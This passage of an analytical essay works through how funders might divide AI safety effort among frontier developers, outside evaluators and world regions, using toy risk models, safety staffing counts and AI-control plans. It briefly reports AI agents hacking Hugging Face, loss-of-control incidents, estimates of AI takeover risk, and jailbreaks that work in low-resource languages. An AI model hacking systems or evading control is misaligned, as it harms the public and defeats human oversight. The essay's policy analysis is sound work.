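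Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some entries in their table are uncertain. They mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together, so the overlap is probably somewhere between independence and the worst case, though we can't tell where from the table.

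Correlation between failures can lower the total risk. If any single failure would be catastrophic, the 1 and 3 split leaves a 9.75% risk when A and B fail independently, but only 5% when they always fail together, because their failures overlap. However, shared weaknesses are dangerous when developers rely on one another as backups.

Researchers have tried to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether sharing components makes the errors of many language models more alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on the models and questions studied and on the agreement expected by chance.

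Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If all questions were equally hard, independent models would both be wrong on 4% of them. But suppose a fifth of the questions are so hard that each model misses 80% of them, while each misses only 5% of the rest. Both models would then be wrong on 13% of the questions, even if they shared no flaw.

The 13% matters to a funder who wants a backup, whatever caused it, but the right remedy depends on the cause, since replacing a shared component won't help if the problem is hard. Mistakes on ordinary questions are weak evidence about how safeguards would fail in a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no established method for modelling what happens when one failure affects many users of AI at once.

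### How developers respond

The way risks combine also affects how much safety work developers will do themselves. Under the sum rule in Varian's model, a contributor cuts its own effort by one unit for every unit others supply. If developer A wants ten units of work done and a funder supplies four, A will do only six. Under the weakest-link rule, a contributor matches the others' effort up to the most it is willing to do. If A is willing to do ten units but developer B does only three, A will also do three. If a funder then raises B's effort to seven, A will match it, adding four units that the funder didn't pay for.

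Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short by the least under the weakest-link rule and by the most under the best-shot rule, where everyone can hope that someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supported this.

Frontier developers are also rivals, so they may respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's baseline case, three competing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut that to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power for capability to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tried, this shift toward capability cancelled between 26% and 34% of the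 reduction in risk. He presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

In the A and B example, suppose faster racing cancels a quarter of each reduction, so that a unit of effort cuts a developer's risk by 37.5% instead of 50%. If any failure is a catastrophe, 1 and 3 is still narrowly the best split, but the effort achieves less, leaving a total risk of 15.4% instead of 9.75%.

### When the funder isn't sure

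A funder has to divide the four units without knowing whether a failure by any developer would be a catastrophe or only the first developer matters. Splitting them 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 2 lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 1 point in the second. The funder should therefore prefer 1 and 3 unless it is more than about 71% confident that only the first developer matters. That threshold assumes an 80% chance that A is first. If the two developers were equally likely to be first, 1 and 3 would be the best split in both cases.

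## Dividing safety work among frontier developers

To apply any of this to real companies, a funder has to know how many safety staff each one already has. The companies don't publish those numbers.

### Who has how many safety staff

For her March 2026 column, Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for their safety staffing figures. They didn't provide any, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. The full column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

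The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119, so the other three had 254 between them. Figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI have also circulated, but they aren't in the column. If they are right, Google DeepMind had only about 50.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty schemes, and fellows on temporary contracts. But it could find only people whose work is visible online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic argued that safety is part of every key team's work, so its count of 119 leaves out many people whose job is to reduce risk.

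The definition was also broad, covering computer security and protecting users' mental health as well as aligning AI systems with human values. A funder who worries mainly about systems escaping control would want a narrower count. The column left out Meta and every Chinese developer. A headcount also doesn't show how much computing power the staff have or whether they can delay a release.

These gaps affect how safety effort is divided. If Anthropic had 238 safety staff instead of the published 119, adding one more would bring half as much benefit on the logarithmic curve.

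### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu suggests that Google DeepMind may build the most capable models, because it has plenty of talent and owns its computers. Anthropic rents computing power, and might lose it if a supplier such as Amazon decided to compete. When Xu wrote, Google DeepMind had also just opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so researchers who had picked Anthropic for its location could now choose either.

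Xu accepted that safety staff at Google DeepMind might get less research done because they would face more politics and bureaucracy. He thought this mattered most if a researcher's impact comes mainly from the research itself, which he considered possible but not very plausible.

One commenter thought productivity probably mattered more than Xu allowed. Strong researchers in one place can learn from each other, and the commenter guessed that Anthropic gives each of them more computing power. If so, returns might increase over some range instead of diminishing, and concentrating researchers would be efficient. The commenter also doubted that Google DeepMind was the better place even for someone seeking influence, since a larger and more bureaucratic company is harder to change.

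Others saw more promise in Google DeepMind. One pointed out that it had done more public work on international coordination, and that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. But Google controls the company, so it isn't clear how much his views would count in a crisis.

A third commenter wanted to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab", meaning the one truly careful company among those building the largest models. The commenter considered Google DeepMind beyond fixing, but struggled to explain why one good developer would help. If any developer's failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, one careful company doesn't help much on its own, though it could set an example. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals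 did. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow shortly afterwards.

Some of the facts behind this exchange have changed since 2024. WYSO describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the makers of the most capable systems, so Google DeepMind had not pulled ahead by then. OpenAI, which Xu left out of the comparison, looks at least as important. Google has since released a new model, Argon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thought it was too early to say whether Argon makes Google more competitive.

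Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic still has a better safety culture than OpenAI, although he has met people at Anthropic who assume they will muddle through. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, and the company fired three safety researchers the same week. If researchers avoid unpleasant workplaces, as Xu suspected, they now have a stronger reason to avoid OpenAI.

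The commenter who hoped for one good developer had also set Anthropic a test. It should explain publicly why the problem is hard, and plan to argue, in some circumstances, for a global shutdown of 20 years or more. Amodei's September essay took a step in that direction by calling on companies and governments to "pace the frontier", but Anthropic is still a long way from passing. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that it was also circulating a draft federal bill under which an order to stop training a model would expire after 45 days.

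Part of the disagreement goes away if you separate research that every company can use from work on one company's own safeguards. For shared research, as in the earlier example of a method that both developers adopt, only productivity matters, which may favour Anthropic. People who put safeguards in place mostly protect the public from their own employer's models, so the number of colleagues already doing that work matters a lot.

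### A few people in an unwilling company

*Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood, is about this second kind of work. Shlegeris imagines a company whose managers only claim to care about the risks of advanced AI, while ten employees take the danger of misaligned systems seriously. The ten have little influence, so they can only use safeguards that take few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. Letting them carry on has to be less trouble than firing them.

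He thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the company's risk, and he would like every major developer to have at least a few. This would give each developer a minimum, justified by marginal benefit rather than fairness. In the comments he added that the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people will already try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more person adds much less. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

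If people were equally effective everywhere, then on the logarithmic curve from the earlier examples, the eleventh person at a company with ten safety staff would add about 11 times as much as the 120th at a company with 119. On the square-root curve, the ratio is about 3.4. A researcher at the careless company could therefore be several times less effective than one at Anthropic and still do more good.

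Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the ten would achieve much. His main objection was that "approximately zero" useful safeguards can be added without making someone's work harder. Big companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and people who have just got something working don't want to change it. He thought one possible exception was to record how staff use the company's AI systems and check the records later, because this would disrupt few people.

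Zac Hatfield-Dodds agreed with Shah and thought Shlegeris had greatly overestimated how much influence and computing power such a group would have. Shlegeris had imagined the ten getting 3% of the company's computing power. A proportional share for ten people among about a thousand researchers would be 1%, and Shah guessed 0.3%, because he expected the company to consider their work less useful than other research. Shah didn't think this mattered much, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

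Another commenter described ways a company could shut the ten out without firing them. It might stop departments from sharing information, or decide never to hire people like them again. It might also have a small trusted group run its most dangerous project, with AI systems doing most of the work.

If Shah and Hatfield-Dodds are right, the first ten people sent to a careless company may achieve almost nothing. That would undermine the comparison with Anthropic, because that comparison assumed early staff add the most. Shah thought a well-chosen group might manage something, and someone who replied to him accepted that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. A funder should therefore consider who goes as well as how many. Three people who are good at persuading engineers might achieve more than ten who prefer writing papers.

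What safety staff should work on depends on which companies are ahead and how careful they are. If one careless company is far ahead, Shlegeris suggests that its more responsible rivals should produce research that the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, safety staff at a careless company should focus on preventing a disaster there and leave the shared research to people elsewhere.

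In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes a wider range of scenarios, ordered by how much political will there is to deal with the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work |
| B | The United States government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
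| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He estimates that the risk of AI systems taking over ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. After considering how likely and how risky each plan is, he concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which both depend heavily on what people inside the companies do. Under Plan E, the priority would be to create more political will.

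These are one researcher's estimates, and the gap between 7% and 75% doesn't measure what safety staff achieve, because the plans also differ in how much time there is and whether governments help. Plan C favours concentrating safety effort at the leading company, provided it is willing to use its lead for safety, while Plan D favours having a small team at every company that might be careless. The leader could be following Plan C while a rival a few months behind has only the small team of Plan D.

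### When outside help replaces a company's own spending

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer's own safety spending stays the same when it receives outside help. But if a funder pays for ten safety researchers, the developer may hire fewer of its own, an effect called crowding out. This has probably mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, because an incident like that gives every developer a stronger commercial reason to pay for safety. Some people in the field now argue that funders should therefore avoid work that companies would soon do anyway.

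Even moderate crowding out can change the best division. In the earlier example, Developers A, B and C had 40, 10 and 0 safety staff, and a funder with thirty more researchers to place did the most good by sending 8, 14 and 8 respectively. Suppose A cuts its own team when outside researchers arrive, while B and C don't. If A cuts more than one post for every three researchers it receives, the funder should send 20 researchers to B, 10 to C and none to A.

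A company that already pays for a lot of safety work has more of it to cut when outside funding arrives, so crowding out gives a funder some reason to favour less careful companies. No one has measured how much crowding out happens at frontier developers. It is probably greatest for work that makes a product more reliable within a few months, and smallest for ambitious research with no commercial use yet or work on how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty.

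The loss also depends on what the company does with the money it saves. The funder has lost little if the company spends it on other safety work, but may have done harm if the company spends it on making its models more capable. The outside researchers might also do the work better, for instance by looking for the cause of a problem when a company under commercial pressure would only hide the symptoms.

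A more surprising version of the argument is about accidents:

1. Small, visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more worried about AI.
2. Worried companies spend more on safety, and worried governments are more willing to regulate.
3. Safety work that prevents small accidents therefore also reduces the effort that would have followed them.

The first two steps have some support. WYSO reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told people that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable. But the argument assumes that a small accident will come before a large one, and that people will draw the right lesson from it. A funder who lets small accidents happen for this reason is gambling with other people's safety. Evaluators can also warn people of a danger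 before an accident by publishing what they find, so the argument counts mainly against fixing problems quietly.

### Does helping careless developers reward them?

If a funder sends effort wherever the risk is highest, developers have a reason to leave safety work to the funder. In the earlier example where any failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, A's risk was 10% and B's was 40%, so B got three of the funder's four units.

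Suppose B now pays for one unit of safety work itself, which cuts its risk to 20% before the funder acts. If the funder can divide units, the best split becomes 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which lowers each developer's risk to about 3.5%. B gets half a unit less free help because it paid for a unit itself. If it had still received all three free units, its risk would have fallen to 2.5%.

With these numbers, maximising expected benefit works like a 50% tax on B's own effort. An equal split has no such effect, because B would get two units whatever it did, and paying for one more would cut its risk from 10% to 5%. This argument for equal shares doesn't depend on fairness. A maximiser can avoid the tax effect by fixing the shares before the developers decide what to spend, but those shares would be out of date if a developer later changed.

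The tax matters only if the developer wants the help. A rich company is unlikely to run its safety programme badly to get a few free researchers. Free evaluators may be more attractive now that large developers have promised to hire outside auditors and would otherwise have to pay for them.

Charging companies for their evaluations would remove the reward for carelessness, but it might compromise the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A common pool, like the one described earlier for governments, would avoid both problems if an independent body assigned the evaluators. A careless company would pay however much attention it received, and no evaluator would depend on a single client.

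If evaluators can publish unfavorable findings, sending more of them to a careless developer may discourage carelessness, because companies usually prefer not to have critics on site. A funder can therefore worry less about rewarding carelessness when it sends evaluators than when it sends researchers who do the company's safety work for it.

### A fixed share of every budget

Another approach is to make developers do more safety work themselves. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, far more than they seem to spend now. A third of the 11,000 employees in Olson's column would be about 3,700 safety workers, ten times the number Glass.ai found and more than three times McAleese's estimate for the whole world. The comparison is rough, because a share of staff isn't a share of the research budget and many of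 those employees aren't researchers. Still, the companies could not find so many qualified people quickly. They would probably spend much of the money on computing power or relabel existing work as safety.

Relabelling other work as safety work would be hard to prevent. Anthropic's claim that safety is part of many people's jobs may well be true, but any developer could say the same to meet a legal target.

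Requiring every developer to spend the same share of its budget on safety puts the most money where budgets are largest, as in the earlier example of a law requiring 1% of revenue. Suppose Developer A has a research budget of 9 units and B has 3, and each must spend a third on its own safety work, so A spends 3 units and B spends 1. If any failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, the total risk falls from 46% to 21%. If the two companies had instead pooled the same 4 units and spent 1 at A and 3 at B, the risk would have fallen to 9.75%. The difference would be much smaller if only the first developer to reach some critical capability mattered and A were likely to get there first.

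Even so, 21% is much better than 46%. A fixed share increases the total, especially at companies that would otherwise spend nothing. It can also limit crowding out if the law counts only what a developer pays for itself, because the developer then can't use outside help as a reason to go below the required share.

A voluntary share is much weaker. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment team", led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. Hatfield-Dodds says the company "promised and then yanked" the computing power.

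He also describes the promise as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "to date", to be used over four years. If a developer's computing power later grows tenfold, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one. He therefore thought that 3% of a company's current computing power, the amount in Shlegeris's scenario, was probably more than OpenAI had pledged. A useful rule would have to be based on the current total and specify who checks it.

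### Evaluators and auditors since September 2026

The commitments developers made in autumn 2026 concern oversight rather than spending. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company should have four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to follow up on problems. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they should be.

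The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same date.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already named evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two largest arrangements with published staff numbers compare as follows:

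| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two public reports |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

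The details for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. UA.News adds that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

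Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will stay at OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

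The other three have narrower jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and will test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

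Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. If so, a funder shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny, however useful it is.

These teams are tiny. METR has one person inside Anthropic for every 20 safety staff in Glass.ai's count. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

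### The same scrutiny for everyone, or more where the risk is greatest

Krell asks for scrutiny in proportion to risk. The accord instead sets the same duties for every signatory, although Nvidia mainly makes chips and OpenAI builds some of the most capable models. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to bank supervision, which is also weighted by risk, since regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks but not in small ones.

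Suppose a body has twelve evaluators for six developers. The chance of an unnoticed dangerous flaw is 40% at one developer, 20% at another, 10% at each of two others and 5% at each of the last two. Each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of finding a developer's flaw, so a team of *n* finds it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table gives the expected number of flaws found. The last column assumes that the body has mixed up the most dangerous developer with one of the safest.

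| How the body assigns twelve evaluators | If its estimates are right | If it mixes up two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Two at each developer | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One at each, and the other six by risk | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| All twelve by risk | 0.45 | 0.18 |

With good estimates, assigning every evaluator by risk finds 40% more flaws than an equal split. Guaranteeing each developer one evaluator and assigning the rest by risk gives up only a small part of that gain, and it ensures that someone examines the dangerous company even if its reputation is undeservedly good. If the estimates are either good or misleading in this way, the guarantee works best when the body is between about 45% and 69% confident that they are good. Below that range an equal split is better, and above it assigning everyone by risk is better.

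Confidence is probably low, because outsiders have only just begun to see inside these companies. That favours starting with an evaluator at every developer, then shifting scrutiny towards the riskier ones as the reports come in.

Nobody can currently move evaluators this way. Each company chooses its own evaluators and decides what they may see, so the most secretive developer can arrange the weakest scrutiny. Evaluators have some leverage, since METR could decline to work where it can't publish, but that would leave a secretive company even less examined. A government could fix this by legally requiring companies to give evaluators access and letting an independent body decide how many evaluators each company gets.

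That body would need a measure of risk that companies can't easily manipulate. It could count known accidents. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, California describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the count depends partly on how honestly a company reports its accidents, and sending more inspectors after every report would encourage companies to report less. The body could instead use the capability of a company's models, which is a weaker sign of how careful the company is but is harder to hide once customers can use the models.

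## Dividing safety work among regions and international bodies

Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI test models that people use all over the world. When one of those models causes harm in Barbados or Kenya, the local authorities have to deal with it, and many can't. The World Bank counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). About 25 countries are low-income, so most of them probably have no team of their own.

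### What governments spend now

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI and set aside $10 million of it for CAISI. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists CAISI's current budget as $11.0 million and its request for the 2027 financial year as $28.0 million. Since a pound is worth more than a dollar, the British institute's budget is over six times CAISI's, and would still be more than twice as large if Congress granted the whole request.

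Neither budget measures safety effort exactly. NIST (2026) lists spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas, and the extra $17 million is partly for "global adoption of American AI". But CAISI's budget leaves out other federal safety money, such as the AI Forge grants to universities. Still, the comparison shows that safety money doesn't have to be in the same country as the developers. A British evaluator can test an American model if the developer provides access.

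Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Kenya is the only African member, no member is from Latin America, and China and India don't belong. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members but not their spending, so it doesn't show whether the EU, Japan or Kenya comes close to the British budget.

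The members mostly share methods. In 2026 they finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose what to measure, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. The French institute also published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends working out which decision a test will inform, then using light tests to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile. A maximiser would agree, since a test that can't change anyone's decision has no expected benefit.

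At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). NIST (2026) says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so other members can't assume that shared guidance is neutral.

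India has instead nominated an institution to a separate UN network for building AI capacity. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* names 14 countries that did so early, including Brazil, China, Kenya and South Africa. By November 2026 the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Capacity-building covers much more than safety, so the centres can't all count as safety institutes.

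### Who gets a seat

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that over 2,600 people applied from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and genders. According to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, the General Assembly then approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

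The rule doesn't give each country an equal share. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*, Germany and the United States have two members each, so the forty members come from at most 38 countries, and at least 155 of the UN's 193 member states have nobody on the panel. The rule doesn't give each person an equal share either, since the United States has only twice as many members as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. It works mainly as a cap. Nationals of the United States and China can't hold more than four seats between them, however much of the world's AI expertise is in those two countries.

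The cap probably reduces expertise only slightly, because there were 65 applicants for every seat. The loss may be greater among specialists in frontier models, many of whom work in those two countries. But the cap applies to nationality, not workplace, so a Nigerian researcher at a Californian company wouldn't take up an American seat.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says such a panel has to balance governments' need for assessments that fit political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence. He warns that institutions lose authority when they get this balance wrong. Spreading the panel's seats helps its legitimacy only if governments don't treat the members as their delegates.

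The *International AI Safety Report* came closer to one seat per country. Its original advisory panel had 32 members, one nominated by each of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The countries were those Britain had invited to its 2023 AI Safety Summit, so more than 160 other UN members had no seat.

Neither panel hands out money or sets rules, so an expected-value maximiser has little reason to object to equal seats on them, provided the members are good enough.

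### The case for working near the developers

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the risks from frontier models come from a few labs in the United States and China. Goldberg published the interview in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, before a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. If Gill is right, finding a flaw in one of those labs' models before release protects everyone who would have used the model.

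Suppose a flaw would do one unit of harm in each of 100 countries. An evaluator at the developer has a 20% chance of finding it in time for the developer to fix it, so the expected benefit is 20 units. An evaluator in one of the 100 countries is three times as likely to succeed, with a 60% chance of preventing the harm there, but the expected benefit is only 0.6 units.

Diminishing returns narrow the gap slowly. If *n* evaluators already work at the developer and each has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw, one more adds

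20 × 0.8ⁿ

This doesn't fall below 0.6 until 16 evaluators are already there. It would fall sooner if they all used similar tests and so missed the same flaws.

The example also assumes that the local evaluator can help only her own country. If she reports the flaw and the developer fixes it everywhere, her work is worth as much as a colleague's in San Francisco. So the case for concentrating evaluators near the developer depends on whether being there lets them see unreleased models or talk to the people who can delay a release. An evaluator elsewhere with the same access may do just as well.

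### The case for building capacity elsewhere

Gill also argued that risks can arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. For example, Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites error rates for leading speech-recognition systems of under 6% in English and over 60% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. An inaccurate transcript could be dangerous if a clinic relied on it.

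According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a brief that the UN panel published in November found that people can get around models' protections more easily in some languages with little training data. This weakness may put everyone at risk, not only the people who speak those languages, because someone in London could use translation software to make a dangerous request in one of them.

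The panel recommends test sets made with native speakers. These are a good use of money even for a funder who seeks only the greatest expected benefit, because one test set can serve every developer and every country where people speak the language. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel also judged data to have the highest reuse value of anything countries invest in to build AI capacity, but to currently get the least investment. However, the tests don't require a national institute, since a developer could hire native speakers directly to write them.

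A national institute is more useful when a government has to decide whether to trust a model. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes two proposals from the Bridgetown summit. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers must be able to cut off an AI system in an emergency, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted companies to accept shared safety principles as a condition of access to markets. Both proposals need someone who can tell when a model is unsafe or a company has broken the principles it accepted. According to TNW (2026), the UN panel's July report warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

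A country could rely on another country's tests, which would be cheaper for most purposes. But it may not want to trust CAISI's tests of an American model, because CAISI's job includes promoting American AI. Even Britain has this worry. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the government's science advisers fear the country will become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology.

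An international agreement depends on some countries much more than others. Inspectors in a country with large data centres could check whether a developer was secretly training a banned model. A country without them has less to inspect, so its institute would add less to the agreement, however much it did for the country's own residents.

Defenders of spreading effort also fear that states left out of the discussion won't cooperate. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. These countries have other potential partners. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that 29 countries signed up to a Chinese-led AI organisation when it launched that month. Its members can still work with others, so this is weak evidence that exclusion drives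 countries away.

The most important holdouts are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("The greatest transfer of power in human history") cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. Giving a small state like Barbados an institute may be fair and useful, but it won't bring in either country.

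### Seats, money and protection

An agreement to treat regions equally could mean equal seats, equal money or equal protection. Suppose regions P, Q and R have the same population and one vote each in a fund with $30 million to spend. All the frontier developers are in P. The risk per resident starts at 100 in P and Q and at 120 in R, on an invented scale.

The first $10 million spent at the developers cuts the risk by 10 in all three regions, the next $10 million by 6 and the last by 3. Local spending has the same diminishing returns but protects only the region that receives it.

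| How the fund spends $30 million | Reduction in risk (P, Q, R) | Risk left (P, Q, R) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in each region | 10, 20, 20 | 90, 80, 100 |
| All of it at the developers in P | 19, 19, 19 | 81, 81, 101 |
| $10 million at the developers, $20 million in R | 10, 10, 26 | 90, 90, 94 |

Spending the same amount in every region reduces risk half as much in P as in each of the other two, for a total reduction of 50. Spending everything in P reduces risk equally in all three regions and gives the greatest total, 57. But R still has the highest risk, and bringing its risk close to the others' lowers the total reduction to 46.

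Every region has one vote however the fund spends its money, but those votes may affect the spending. Q and R each get 20 points of protection from equal spending and 19 if all the money goes to the developers. They would outvote P and choose equal spending, which gives each of them 1 more point but gives P 9 fewer. Equal seats are therefore a bigger concession on a body that controls a budget than on a scientific panel. The American Senate, where each state has two seats, likewise pushed for larger guaranteed minimums in security grants.

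Every region could help set the fund's goals and check its results while technical staff choose where to spend the money. Q and R might accept this if the fund also paid for their incident response. That would leave P with less protection but make the agreement easier to defend at home.

### A first institute or ten more evaluators

Suppose a fund can pay for ten evaluators near a leading developer or for a ten-person institute in Country Z, which has none. There is a 10% chance that the developer's next model has a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm worldwide, so the expected harm is 100. Each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw, and there is a 50% chance that the developer fixes it once somebody has found it. If *n* evaluators are already there, ten more produce an expected benefit of

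100 × 0.5 × (0.8ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹⁰)

Country Z can also expect 20 units of harm from failures that outsiders would miss, such as unsafe answers in its main language. The institute would prevent a quarter of this, for a benefit of 5 units.

| Evaluators already at the developer | Benefit of ten more | Benefit of the institute in Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 |

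Adding evaluators does much more good than staffing the institute when the developer has had little scrutiny, but the institute does more good once about ten people are already scrutinizing the developer. With those ten in place, sending five people to each would produce 6.1 units of benefit if an institute with half its staff did half the good. If the institute needs all ten of its own people to function, the split would produce only 3.6 units, less than either option alone.

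Since METR and Apollo Research have teams of six at Anthropic and OpenAI, the second row may seem the closest to reality. But the companies' own staff also look for flaws, so the true benefit of ten more evaluators could be well below 11.7. A few facts would settle the choice:

- Will the developer let the new evaluators in? If it won't, the fund is comparing 5 units with none.
- How many serious flaws do the people already there miss? Repeating a sample of their tests with a separate team would give some idea.
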